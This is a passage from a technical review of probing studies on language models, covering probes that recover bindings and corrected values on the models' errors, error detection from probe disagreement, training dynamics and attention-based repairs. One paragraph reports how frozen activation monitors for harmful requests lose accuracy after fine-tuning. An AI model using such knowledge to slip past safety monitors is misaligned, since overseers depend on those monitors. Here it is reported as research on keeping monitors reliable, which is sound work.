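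Zhou and colleagues used similar contrasts to study the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. They could match related records using fixed similarities between keys, but they could not detect replacement using fixed scores based on the values. Trained readouts recovered some of the distinctions on artificial pairs of records. However, a readout that receives both records can make the comparison itself, so its success doesn't show that the model had already marked one as replaced. Success with a linear probe on the single hidden state at the period would be better evidence.

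The order of events can also differ from the order of sentences. In the text "On Tuesday, Ben moved to locker 91. On Monday, he had been given locker 52," Ben's current locker is mentioned first. A probe that recovers the last locker mentioned will return 52, while one that recovers the current assignment will return 91.

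## What a correct probe on a wrong answer implies

A probe at the query position may only be reading the answer the model is about to give, so the trials the model gets wrong are the informative ones. If Ben's current number is 91 but the model is about to answer 52, a probe that reads the coming answer also returns 52. Such a probe scores zero on the model's errors, whereas one that recovers the current number independently of the answer could still return 91.

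*Failure-conditioned probe accuracy* is a probe's accuracy on only the trials that the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured it on their entity-obligation task, in which every trial has eight new pairs. They call an error a *legible failure* if a linear probe can still recover the right binding.

Accurate models make few errors to measure, so the researchers decided in advance to report a model's figure only if they expected at least 30 errors in its 200 test trials, which keeps the standard error to about 0.09. This excluded the two most accurate models, Qwen2.5-14B with about 4 errors per test set and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with about 11. On the other 14 models, the probes' accuracy on errors averaged 0.321. This exceeds the present-set baseline of 0.125 by 0.196 (95 percent confidence interval 0.101 to 0.296). A probe that ruled out the model's wrong answer and guessed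 among the other seven obligations would score only 0.143.

The models varied widely:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.535 | 0.653 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.259 | 0.639 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.687 | 0.519 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.230 | 0.337 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.276 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.273 | 0.138 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.109 | 0.077 |

The median was 0.29, and 12 of the 14 models were above the baseline. The probe's accuracy on errors tended to be higher for models that did better on the task (a rank correlation of 0.63). This is the opposite of what one might expect, since weak models fail even on easy trials.

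The probe still failed to recover the binding in most errors. If it recovered the binding in some errors and guessed at random among the eight obligations in the rest, an accuracy of 0.321 would mean that it recovered the binding in about 22 percent of all errors. The average also doesn't identify which errors those were.

The same pattern appeared in eight more models in the second implementation, which used lists of four pairs with no random tokens before the question. When the models answered incorrectly, probe accuracy ranged from 0.474 to 0.799, against a baseline of 0.25.

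### An error detector built on disagreement

If a probe is often right when the model is wrong, a disagreement between them may be a sign of an error. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned this into a score:

c = +p if the probe and the model agree, −p if they disagree

where p is the probe's confidence in its own top choice. Suppose the probe gives 91 a probability of 0.8. The score is 0.8 if the model answers 91 and −0.8 if it answers 52. The probe's confidence alone is 0.8 either way, so it can't separate the right answer from the wrong one.

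The researchers used AUROC to compare how well different scores separate right answers from wrong ones, on all 200 test trials and all 16 models. The table shows how much better the disagreement score did than three measures that need only the model's output:

| Alternative | Advantage of the disagreement score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence (gap between its top two logits) | +0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
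| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | +0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy of the model's probabilities | +0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, with a difference of 0.003. The disagreement score's advantage over entropy is also unclear, since it beat entropy on nine models and lost on seven. Its largest advantages were on OPT-1.3B, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-1.4B, the three models whose errors were most legible. Entropy also requires neither a probe nor labeled examples.

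On six models, the researchers trained a probe once and then changed the words in the pairs, the filler text or the amount of filler in the test data. The detector still beat the model's confidence in every case, by an average of 0.100. When they made two of these changes at once, it did worse than the model's confidence on one of the six models.

The probe still has one advantage in the comparison with output measures, because it learned from 400 labeled trials while confidence and entropy are fixed formulas. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, avoided this imbalance. They trained one detector on the text of the prompt and answer, the token probabilities and the consistency of repeated answers, then added a hidden state. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the hidden state raised AUROC by only 0.004 on a task about made-up cybersecurity identifiers and by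 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. Both studies tested facts from training, so the results may not carry over to bindings.

### What the logits contain beyond the answer

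In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli and colleagues interpreted above-baseline probe accuracy on the model's errors as measuring "bindings the model held but did not use." Two of the three researchers, Ravulapalli and Chadha, later showed that this doesn't follow. A correct probe on a wrong answer shows that the hidden state contains information missing from the answer, but that information may still be present in the logits.

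Let Z be the right answer, R the final hidden state at the query position, S the list of logits for the candidate answers, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest logit. The model computes S from R, so once R is known, S adds nothing:

H(Z | R) = H(Z | R, S)

Taking R away can increase the uncertainty about Z or leave it the same, but cannot reduce it, so H(Z | R, S) ≤ H(Z | S). The same argument applies to S and Ẑ, because the logits determine the top candidate. Together, these steps give

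H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The difference between the first two terms is the information about the right answer that is in the hidden state but not in the candidates' logits. The difference between the last two is the information lost by keeping only the top candidate. Comparing a probe on R with the model's answer doesn't separate these two differences, so all the information missing from the answer could still be in the logits.

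Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which this happens. There are two equally common labels, 0 and 1. The hidden state is simply the label, R = Z, and the two logits are 0 and Z − 2:

| Right label | Hidden state | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

The model always picks class zero, so it is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state is right on every one of those errors, but so is a decoder given only the logits, because the second logit is −2 for one label and −1 for the other. In bits, H(Z | R) and H(Z | S) are both zero, while H(Z | Ẑ) is one. The model's only fault is a constant bias against the second class, and adding 1.5 to that class's logit would make it right every time. A probe trained on the correct labels can learn to compensate for such a bias and so appear to have found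 hidden information.

A model's top few logits can leave out information that its hidden layers contain. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked image models whether a certain object was in a picture, then tried to predict the object's attributes from different parts of the output. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on the top two logits, in practice those for "yes" and "no," predicted the object's color with 14 percent accuracy, where chance was about 12 percent. A probe on the top 30 to 40 logits reached 84 percent, almost the same as the 85 percent from the best hidden layer.

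For bindings, Ravulapalli and Chadha compared decoders using Pythia-1.4B's final hidden state and its logits, and found no clear advantage for the hidden state across all test trials. The prompts listed six pairs, drawn from 25 candidate obligations, with different wording for training, validation and testing. On the 193 test trials that the fully trained model got wrong, the logit decoder's loss minus the state decoder's was −0.007, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162, so the hidden state had no detectable advantage on the errors either.

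This is weak evidence that the hidden state and the logits contain equal information. The decoders had only 20 training examples per obligation, and the researchers tested one model with one wording. Both decoders also performed close to chance on the errors. The state decoder was right 14.0 percent of the time and the logit decoder 18.1 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing among the six obligations in the list. Since neither decoder could recover the binding, comparing them provides little evidence about which input contains more information about it.

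The small sample also puts the state decoder at a disadvantage. The logits are a linear function of the final hidden state, so with unlimited data a linear decoder on the state could do at least as well as one on the logits. With few examples, the state's many extra dimensions make overfitting easier. That probably explains why, at an early checkpoint, the logit decoder's loss was 1.811 lower than the state decoder's.

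A second task gives some evidence that the logits already contain what the probes find. Six models had to predict a variable's value in Python programs. When the models answered wrongly, probes recovered the right value at a rate well above the present-set baseline, but no probe did better than the model's own logits. The recovered value was the model's second choice 29 to 41 percent of the time.

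The inequality also covers only the last hidden state, while the probes in *Legible Failures* read earlier layers, such as the 11th or 12th of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By the end of training, a probe at the best layer was 0.317 more accurate than one at the final layer. The binding may therefore become harder to read before the model computes any logits, though later layers may only change its format rather than remove it.

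### What changes during training

Pythia's developers published copies of the models, called checkpoints, from many points in training. Ravulapalli and Chadha used them to follow the errors of Pythia-1.4B, with 400 trials at each checkpoint and a probe layer chosen separately for each:

| Training step | Model's errors | Errors on which the probe was right | Of these, errors where the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 1/6 |
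|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 | 11 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 | 10 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 | 22 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 | 78 |

During training, the model's accuracy rose from 18 to 32 percent, while the share of its errors that the probe got right rose from 23 to 83 percent. Training therefore made the binding much easier to read, but the model did not use it as often as the probe could read it. By the end, some of these errors were near misses, in which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least one in six, the same as an even guess. In the other 147, the probability was lower. The logits could still have contained the information in those cases, because a decoder can use the pattern of all the scores.

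In the researchers' separate decoder comparison, the right answer also came closer to being the model's top choice. It ranked second in 5 percent of errors at step 1,000 and in 22 percent at the end, and the median gap between its logit and the highest logit fell from 2.9 to 1.6.

In a second implementation, run on every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, there was no detectable difference in when probe accuracy and the model's accuracy began to rise. The results therefore do not show that the model learned to represent bindings before it learned to answer with them. The test was limited because probe accuracy was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint. Probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972 while the model's accuracy reached 0.610, and the gap grew by 0.179 with each tenfold increase in training. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, probe accuracy never clearly rose above the baseline.

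For some tasks, there is a clear delay between when a model encodes information and when its output reflects it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits also has to be learned. After "The keys to the cabinet," an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B scored "is" higher than "are." Applying the fully trained model's output matrix to the same hidden state made "are" score higher. In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance.

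To test whether the output matrix determines when the gap closes, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned. Faster learning closed the gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss. A lagging output matrix could therefore explain some of the early binding errors. It is less likely to explain the later ones, because the matrix changes most in about the first 1 percent of Pythia's training, while the binding gap is widest at the end.

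Later training can narrow the gap. In OLMo-2-7B, errors in 400 trials fell from 194 for the base model to 58 for the version fine-tuned on example responses, while probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. Further stages of training changed both figures little.

### Frozen and refitted probes

To compare checkpoints, a researcher can train a probe once and apply it unchanged to later versions of the model (a *frozen* probe), or train a new one for each version (a *refitted* probe). A frozen probe tests whether the old readout still works, while a refitted probe tests whether any linear readout can still recover the information.

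Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a frozen probe with a refitted one while a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model underwent reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, whereas the refitted probe's fell only to 0.792. Refitting the probe to the new hidden states thus recovered about half of the 15-percentage-point loss, which a researcher with only the frozen probe might have taken as evidence that the model was losing its bindings. The remaining loss may reflect lost information or information that had become harder for a linear probe to read.

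In a broader test, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes to detect harmful requests, private information and two other properties, then froze them and updated the models in 12 ways. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent, depending on the method. In a check of 42 cases, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance, so the information had mostly survived, but in a changed form that the frozen probe no longer matched. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning a model to refuse requests made frozen probes unreliable, while lower precision alone did not have a comparable effect.

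The disagreement detector would have this problem in use, since its operator would normally keep the same probe through several updates. If the probe no longer fit the model, its output would differ from correct answers, and the detector would flag them as errors.

### Facts that the model never states

Researchers have made a similar claim about facts learned in training. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reported that hidden states contain information about correct answers that models don't give. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on hidden states, with only a few dozen labeled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did.

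Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the claim precise. They defined how well a model knows a fact, under a given scoring method, as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and added the right answer if it was missing. A linear probe on the hidden states ranked the answers better than three scores based on the model's output probabilities, by a relative margin of 40 percent on average. The margin was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 9 percent of the questions, the right answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

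Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible score based on the output, but they tested only a few. Unlike the output scores, the probe was also trained on labeled questions. As with bindings, a decoder trained on the output probabilities might narrow the gap between them.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that such probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something from training. A model may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago" and wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with the same word. Both answers draw on a strong association between Obama and Chicago. When the model gives a birthplace for someone it has hardly any information about, it has no such association to draw on.

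The researchers sorted errors into these two kinds by blocking attention to the person's name and measuring how much the model's output changed. They counted an error as based on an association if the output changed more than it did on average for correct answers. On LLaMA-3-8B, probes separated correct answers from errors without an association with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but from errors based on an association with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69. Errors without an association were about five times as common, so a probe could do well on the whole set mainly by detecting recall.

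This objection doesn't apply to freshly sampled bindings, because the pairs are new in every trial and nothing the model learned in training links an entity to its obligation. A probe that detected only recall would do no better than chance at picking the right obligation from the eight in the list. A version of the problem returns with corrected values, because the text itself has associated both 52 and 91 with Ben.

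## Corrected values: what probes find when a model repeats the old one

If a text gives two locker numbers for Ben, a probe can find both and still return the wrong one. Two papers from September 2026 tested whether probes recover the current value when the model answers wrongly. Guo and colleagues found that the current value was usually recoverable when the model gave an old one, but Ravulapalli and colleagues found that their probe did little better than guessing once later instructions had replaced earlier ones.

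### When the old value comes back

In the simplest task that Guo and colleagues used, a prompt reassigns a variable several times among unrelated lines and then asks for its current value. With two, four or eight old values, Qwen2.5-7B gave 333 wrong answers, of which 331 were old values of the right variable and two were other values from the prompt. It was nearly perfect on prompts of the same length that never reassigned the variable. When the variable was reassigned, errors were more common in longer prompts. With two old values, accuracy was 91 percent in prompts of 20 lines and 70 percent in prompts of 80.

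Such errors make up a smaller share of all errors in other tests. On an existing benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen answered about 70 percent of questions correctly whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. Old preferences made up 82 percent of its errors when it wrote the answer, but 29 percent when it chose. The share of errors that matched an earlier state of the item asked about was 1.4 percent on a benchmark with events hidden in long books and 25.9 percent on one with boxes whose contents change.

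For the probing experiments, the researchers built 1,200 dialogues in which a user sets preferences for music, meals and learning style. The user changes the preference being tested one, two, three, four or six times. In half of the dialogues, the user mentions the most recent old value again near the end, with a remark such as "I am still thinking about jazz." Qwen gave the current value in 471 dialogues and an old value in 589, and 507 of those 589 contained this extra mention.

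The remark is ambiguous, since a reader could take it as a change of mind. The researchers therefore tried other wordings in the same 600 dialogues:

| What the user says near the question | Qwen2.5-7B: current value / old value | GPT-4o: current value / old value |
|---|---|---|
| Still thinking about the old value | 12.3% / 84.8% | 79.7% / 19.0% |
| The old value is no longer current | 62.5% / 25.5% | 98.5% / 0.0% |
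| Neutral text without the old value | 62.3% / 17.0% | 95.0% / 2.8% |

The ambiguity caused much of the original effect, but not all of it. In a separate test, every dialogue contained a statement that the old value was obsolete, and the researchers changed only where that statement appeared. Moving the statement close to the question raised Qwen's rate of old-value answers from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4o gave no old values with the statement in either position.

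*When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports a similar effect for systems that store facts and supply them to a model. On 130 questions about current values, accuracy was 95.4 percent when the context contained only the current value and 84.6 percent when it also included the old one, in the form "was A; is now B." The share of answers that gave the old value rose from 0.8 to 14.6 percent.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on the logs of 2,048 operations. Each log tracks 16 items in 16 slots, and each operation that takes effect rotates the contents of two to four slots. All 13 wrong answers that Opus completed named an item that had once been in the slot, but this is little evidence that it repeated an old value, because after so many rotations nearly every item has been in every slot. In one failure that the researchers traced, Opus worked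 backward correctly through 210 moves and then followed the wrong slot, which looks more like a slip in a long calculation than the return of an old value. The failure also can't be compared directly with the probe results, which come from much smaller open models and questions that require no calculation.

### The probe on old-value errors

Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the query position in the final layer (layer 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). The probe classified each state as one of 21 values, seven for each preference. They divided the dialogues into five folds and scored each fold with a probe trained on the other four.

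| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy on all dialogues | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| Mean probability of the current value when the model gave an old value | 84.8% | 82.2% |
| Mean probability of the current value when the model gave another preference's value | 86.5% | 86.3% |

With shuffled labels, the mean probability of the current value was between 3.2 and 6.4 percent. With the real labels, and after an adjustment for prompt length, the mean probability was about 7 percentage points lower on old-value errors than on correct answers in both models.

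These figures are mean probabilities, but they imply a minimum accuracy. A value with a probability above 0.5 must be the probe's first choice. If the probe gave the current value more than 0.5 in a share *f* of the errors, the mean could be at most *f* + 0.5(1 − *f*). For Qwen's mean of 0.848, the probe's first choice must therefore have been the current value on at least about 70 percent of the old-value errors. For Llama, the minimum is about 64 percent.

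The probe finds the corrected value in cases where the model repeats the old one, so it can't be reading only the model's answer. However, the output scores could have contained the same information.

### What mention counts could contribute

Shuffled labels are too weak a baseline for this probe. A probe that detects only which preference the question is about can narrow the choice from 21 values to seven. If it also detects which of those seven appear in the dialogue, it can guess among two to seven values, depending on how many times the user changed the preference.

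Mention counts could also help a probe. The assistant's replies don't repeat the values, so each value normally appears once. But in the half of the dialogues with the extra remark, the most recent old value appears twice. A probe that detects this repetition can rule that value out, which leaves only the current value if there is just one old value.

Because the design has equal numbers of dialogues for each number of changes, we can calculate the mean probability that a well-calibrated probe would give the current value:

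| What the probe recovers | Dialogues without the extra mention | Dialogues with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| The preference in the question | 14% | 14% |
| Which of its values appear | 29% | 29% |
| Which appear, and which one appears twice | 29% | 45% |

About 86 percent of Qwen's old-value errors came from dialogues with the extra mention. If those errors were spread evenly over the numbers of changes, a probe using only mention counts would give the current value a mean probability of about 43 percent. That is far above the result with shuffled labels, but only about half of the 84.8 percent the probe reached. Mention counts may have helped the probe, but they can't fully explain its score.

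Scoring the probe on the 82 old-value errors in dialogues without the extra mention would be a simple check. Every value appears once in those dialogues, so the probe couldn't use counts to tell values apart, and a high score would remove the concern.

Position is harder to rule out. Three updates to other preferences always come between the current assignment and the question. If that distance varies little, a probe could favor whichever value was set about that far back, without detecting that it replaced another. Label frequency is not a problem, because each of the 21 values is the right answer in 57 or 58 dialogues.

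### Attention divided among old values

If the current value is recoverable, the model must go wrong in choosing among the values. Guo and colleagues propose that attention at the query position favors the old values, which they call *attention drift*. They illustrate it with a one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the current value has an attention score of s_c and the *k* old values have scores s₁ to s_k, then

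P(current) = exp(s_c) / [exp(s_c) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_k)]

If all the old values have the same score, and the current value's score is higher by Δ, this becomes

P(current) = 1 / (1 + k · exp(−Δ))

Suppose Δ is 2, so the current value gets about 7.4 times as much attention as any one old value. With one old value, the model gives the current one 88 percent of the time. This falls to 65 percent with four old values, 48 percent with eight, and 10 percent with 64, even though the current value and its score haven't changed. With eight old values, Δ would have to rise from 2 to about 4.1 for the current value to keep the odds it had against one.

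The formula leaves out how the model chooses its answer. In most of these experiments, the models always gave the answer with the highest score rather than drawing one at random. With eight old values in the example, the current value has 48 percent of the attention and each old value only 6.5 percent, so such a model would still be right. It would be wrong only if a single old value outscored the current one. That becomes more likely as old values accumulate, because their scores vary. If each of the eight had an independent 5 percent chance of outscoring the current value, the chance that at least one would do so is 34 percent.

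Repetition works differently, because two mentions of one value support the same answer. If the current value scores 0.5 higher than each of two mentions of an old value, it gets 45 percent of the attention, and the two old mentions together get 55 percent. The model would then give the old value even though the current assignment is the strongest single match. This fits the large effect of repeating an old value near the question.

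The measurements support the account better in some models than in others. The researchers computed the share of attention that goes to old assignments, out of the total for old and current ones:

ρ = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Five models shifted attention toward old values, compared with dialogues of the same length without a conflicting update, even when they answered correctly.

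### Replacing parts of the computation

To find out which parts of the computation affect the answer, Guo and colleagues paired 120 prompts on which Qwen failed with versions on which it succeeded. The successful versions had the same values in the same places, but their earlier assignments belonged to other variables. The researchers copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how much of the difference between the runs this restored, using the gap *g* between the scores of the current and old values:

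R = 100 × (g after replacement − g failed) / (g successful − g failed)

| Component copied from the successful run | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Keys of all the assignments | 11.1% |
| Query at the final position | 11.2% |

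Late hidden states may restore the right answer because they already contain it. The result for the keys, the vectors that attention matches against the question, is more informative. But in the successful prompts the old values belonged to other variables, so their keys probably indicated a different variable from the one in the question. Copying those keys shows that the old values compete because they match the variable in the question, but not how a model normally selects the latest match.

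The negative result for the current assignment's key may be a clue. In the failed prompt, but not in the successful one, the model computed that key after reading earlier values of the same variable. The original key may therefore contain a sign that the assignment is an update, and replacing the key would remove that sign.

Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, allowed more thorough tests of individual attention heads. Removing the heads that most favored old values corrected 38.4 percent of the old-value errors that had not been used to choose those heads, while removing random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7 percent. One head put 57 percent of its attention on the current value when the model answered correctly, but 8 percent when the model made an error. What the head copied from the current value when attending to it hardly changed between the two cases.

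In Pythia, the text after a correction also affected whether the model repeated the old value. In 39 of 121 failures, the model already favored the old value right after the update, and in the other 82 it did so only after later turns. Copying the update's key from a successful run corrected 93 percent of the errors when the question came immediately after the update, but 9 percent when it came after the rest of the dialogue, which included another mention of the old value. Dokme and Heck found a related change in larger models by blocking attention to either the old or the new mention. Right after an update, all eight models they tested depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, depended more on the old one.

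### Redirecting attention to the current value

Guo and colleagues propose a repair that adds a bias β to the attention scores of the current value's tokens and subtracts it from those of the old values' tokens, in selected heads at the final position of the prompt. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by exp(2β). If the old values had three times as much attention as the current one, a bias of 2 would give the current value about 18 times as much as the old ones. An adaptive version chooses β for each prompt to reach a target ratio and makes no change if the ratio is already high enough.

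These are results on 960 dialogues that the researchers had not used to choose the heads or settings:

| Model and bias | Original accuracy | With redirected attention | With a reminder in the prompt | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | 395 of 467 |
| Gemma-2-9B, adaptive | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 407 of 455 |
| Mistral-7B, adaptive | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | 564 of 674 |
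| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fixed | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% | 13 of 491 |

The models kept at least 98 percent of their originally correct answers. Applying the same kind of bias to random positions had almost no effect, and reversing the bias lowered accuracy.

Redirecting attention requires a program that first finds the current value in the text, and that program could answer the question itself. A reminder that uses the same program to state the current value just before the question worked better in the Qwen and Mistral models. Redirecting attention is therefore more useful as an experiment than as a tool. It shows that attention can determine which value the model gives, but not that a shift in attention caused the original errors. It corrected 85 percent of Llama's old-value errors, although Llama's attention to old values was hardly higher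 on those errors than on correct answers.

Other experiments suggest that attention to the old value explains only some errors. Dokme and Heck blocked models' attention to the old mention, which corrected 17 of 28 old-value errors (61 percent) in Qwen2.5-7B and 47 of 121 (39 percent) in Llama-3.1-8B. Blocking attention to random or unrelated text corrected 7 to 11 percent.

An old value can also influence the answer through later words, because the model computed their hidden states while the old value was visible. Zhou and colleagues tested this with questions that require combining several facts, some of which the text had updated. With the old records hidden, Qwen3-32B answered 84.2 percent of questions about the current facts correctly. When they also recomputed the later hidden states without those records, accuracy rose to 95.7 percent.

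Hiding a whole record can also do harm. In another test, one record gave a duration as 12 hours, and a later one changed it to 18 and said to keep the earlier unit. Hiding the first record made all eight models favor the new number more strongly, but six gave complete answers less often, with errors such as missing units or a failure to stop. Hiding only the old number avoided this problem.

### An overwritten binding that the probe does not recover

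Ravulapalli and colleagues changed their entity-obligation task in two ways. In the overwritten version, a later instruction replaces the obligation paired with an entity. In the scoped version, a pairing holds only within a stated part of the text. On trials that Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, the probe's accuracy was 0.307 for overwritten pairs and 0.284 for scoped ones. On the original task, with eight pairs and no changes, it was 0.639.

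The researchers describe the two lower figures as near the present-set baseline. That description fits lists of four pairs, as in their second implementation, where guessing among the four would be right 25 percent of the time. With eight pairs, the baseline would be 12.5 percent, and 0.307 would be well above it.

Stating in the prompt that a later instruction replaces the earlier one didn't improve accuracy, which was 0.221 with the rule and 0.249 without it. The researchers conclude that the errors depend on the type of change, rather than on the difficulty of the task or the rule being left unstated.

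The probe's accuracy of 0.307 doesn't show how it failed. It may often have found neither of an entity's obligations, or it may have found both but usually predicted the old one. The share of its errors that were old values would distinguish these cases. In the second case, the probe would still be recovering an outdated binding.

### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect a probe:

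| | Guo and colleagues | Ravulapalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, tuned to follow instructions | Pythia-1.4B, without such tuning |
| Layer | Last | Chosen on separate data; near the middle in the original task |
| Text | Dialogues about three preferences, each with its own seven values | Lists in which any obligation can go with any entity |
| Measure on errors | Mean probability of the current value | Share of errors on which the probe's first choice is right |
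| Main shortcuts left open | Mention counts, position | Position |

The choice of measure can't explain the gap, because a mean probability of 84.8 percent implies an accuracy of at least 70 percent. The choice of model could explain part of it. In Pythia-160M, a probe gave the current value a mean probability of 0.81 right after the update but only 0.35 at the final question, on trials where the model returned the old value. Probes with shuffled labels reached at most about 0.22. The current value was much harder to recover at the query position than in Qwen or Llama, even though the same researchers designed the tests.

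The text probably affects the probe's score as well. "Jazz" can only be a music genre, so a probe that detects the question's topic only has to find the latest music value. In the entity-obligation task, the probe also has to recover a pairing drawn at random for each trial. It might therefore score much lower on that task even if the model represents the order of updates equally well in both.

A third result shows that the choice of model isn't the whole explanation. Dokme and Heck probed the same versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as Guo and colleagues, but at layers 20 and 23. They used pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue indicating which one applied. Across eight models, the probe chose the current value 51.0 to 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nonlinear probes did no better. On the items that the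 probe got wrong, Mistral-24B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B still chose the current value 76 to 82 percent of the time, so the low probe scores don't mean that every model lacked the information.

The two studies probed at different positions as well as different layers. Guo and colleagues probed just before the model gave the value. Dokme and Heck probed just before the model wrote a database query, when it had not yet named the type of information it would fill in, such as a price range. In a related test, they supplied that name and probed at the next position, and accuracy at identifying a value rose from 18–31 percent to 62–94 percent. This fits the evidence from Tang and colleagues that models assemble a value when asked for it. Repeating the test of old and new values at the later position would show whether the probe can tell which one is current.

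### An experiment that could decide

A joint experiment would run both kinds of model on both kinds of text. In one kind of text, each person's locker number would come from a separate list, as with the preferences, and in the other, all the numbers would come from one shared list, as with the obligations. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of people, the number of corrections and the amount of training data. In both, each old and current number would appear equally often, and the position of the last correction would vary.

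The researchers would train probes at every layer, and score them only on the model's errors. They would adjust the number of corrections until each model made several hundred errors. Different outcomes would favor different explanations:

| Outcome | Likely explanation of the original disagreement |
|---|---|
| Probes succeed on Qwen and Llama with both texts, but not on Pythia | The model |
| Probes succeed on all the models with separate lists, but not with a shared list | Arbitrary pairings |
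| Probes succeed at the last layer, but not near the middle | The layer |
| Probes fail everywhere once mentions are equal and positions vary | Shortcuts in the preference dialogues |

Swapping only the old and current assignments would then test whether a successful probe follows the correction. A decoder trained on the candidates' logits would show whether the probe adds information beyond the output scores. Larger models will probably do better on both texts, and all models will probably do worse with a shared list. The Pythia-160M results suggest the first effect, and the extra step of recovering an arbitrary pairing is a reason to expect the second.

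### Models that retract a wrong answer

A model that has just written "52" could still correct itself in the next few words. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when models retract wrong answers about facts learned in training. For example, they asked a model to name a politician born in New York City, supplied its own earlier answer, "Hillary Clinton," and let it continue. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, such as by giving a different birthplace for Clinton. Even so, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted at most 26 percent of these answers, and in one case 1.5 percent. Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53 percent.

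The researchers trained a linear probe on right and wrong answers from three other sets of questions and applied it to the hidden state just after the model's answer. The probe predicted whether the model would retract the answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. They interpret its output as the model's momentary "belief" about the answer, which can differ from how the model responds when asked separately. Measures of uncertainty, such as how often the model gave the same answer when sampled five times, predicted retraction barely better than chance.

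An intervention supported this interpretation. The researchers computed the difference between the average hidden states after right and wrong answers and used it to shift the models' hidden states. Shifting toward "wrong" made models retract more than 70 percent of wrong answers, and shifting toward "right" reduced retractions to nearly zero. Shifting toward "wrong" also made models retract many correct answers, so it changed how they treated an answer without making them better at judging it. Fine-tuning improved their judgment, raising the share of wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B retracted on one dataset from 26 to 85 percent. The original probe also predicted correctness better after fine-tuning.

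Attention worked differently here than in the old-value errors. Yang and Jia copied parts of the shifted run into a normal one, after adding the word "is" to the answer so that Llama would continue. Copying the attention weights raised the retraction rate for wrong answers only from 57 to 59 percent, whereas copying the value vectors, which carry the content that attention moves, raised it to 98 percent. Here, what later words received from the answer mattered much more than how strongly they attended to it. A probe for whether the model treats "52" as wrong would therefore test something different from a probe for "91", and either could succeed when the other fails.

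## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

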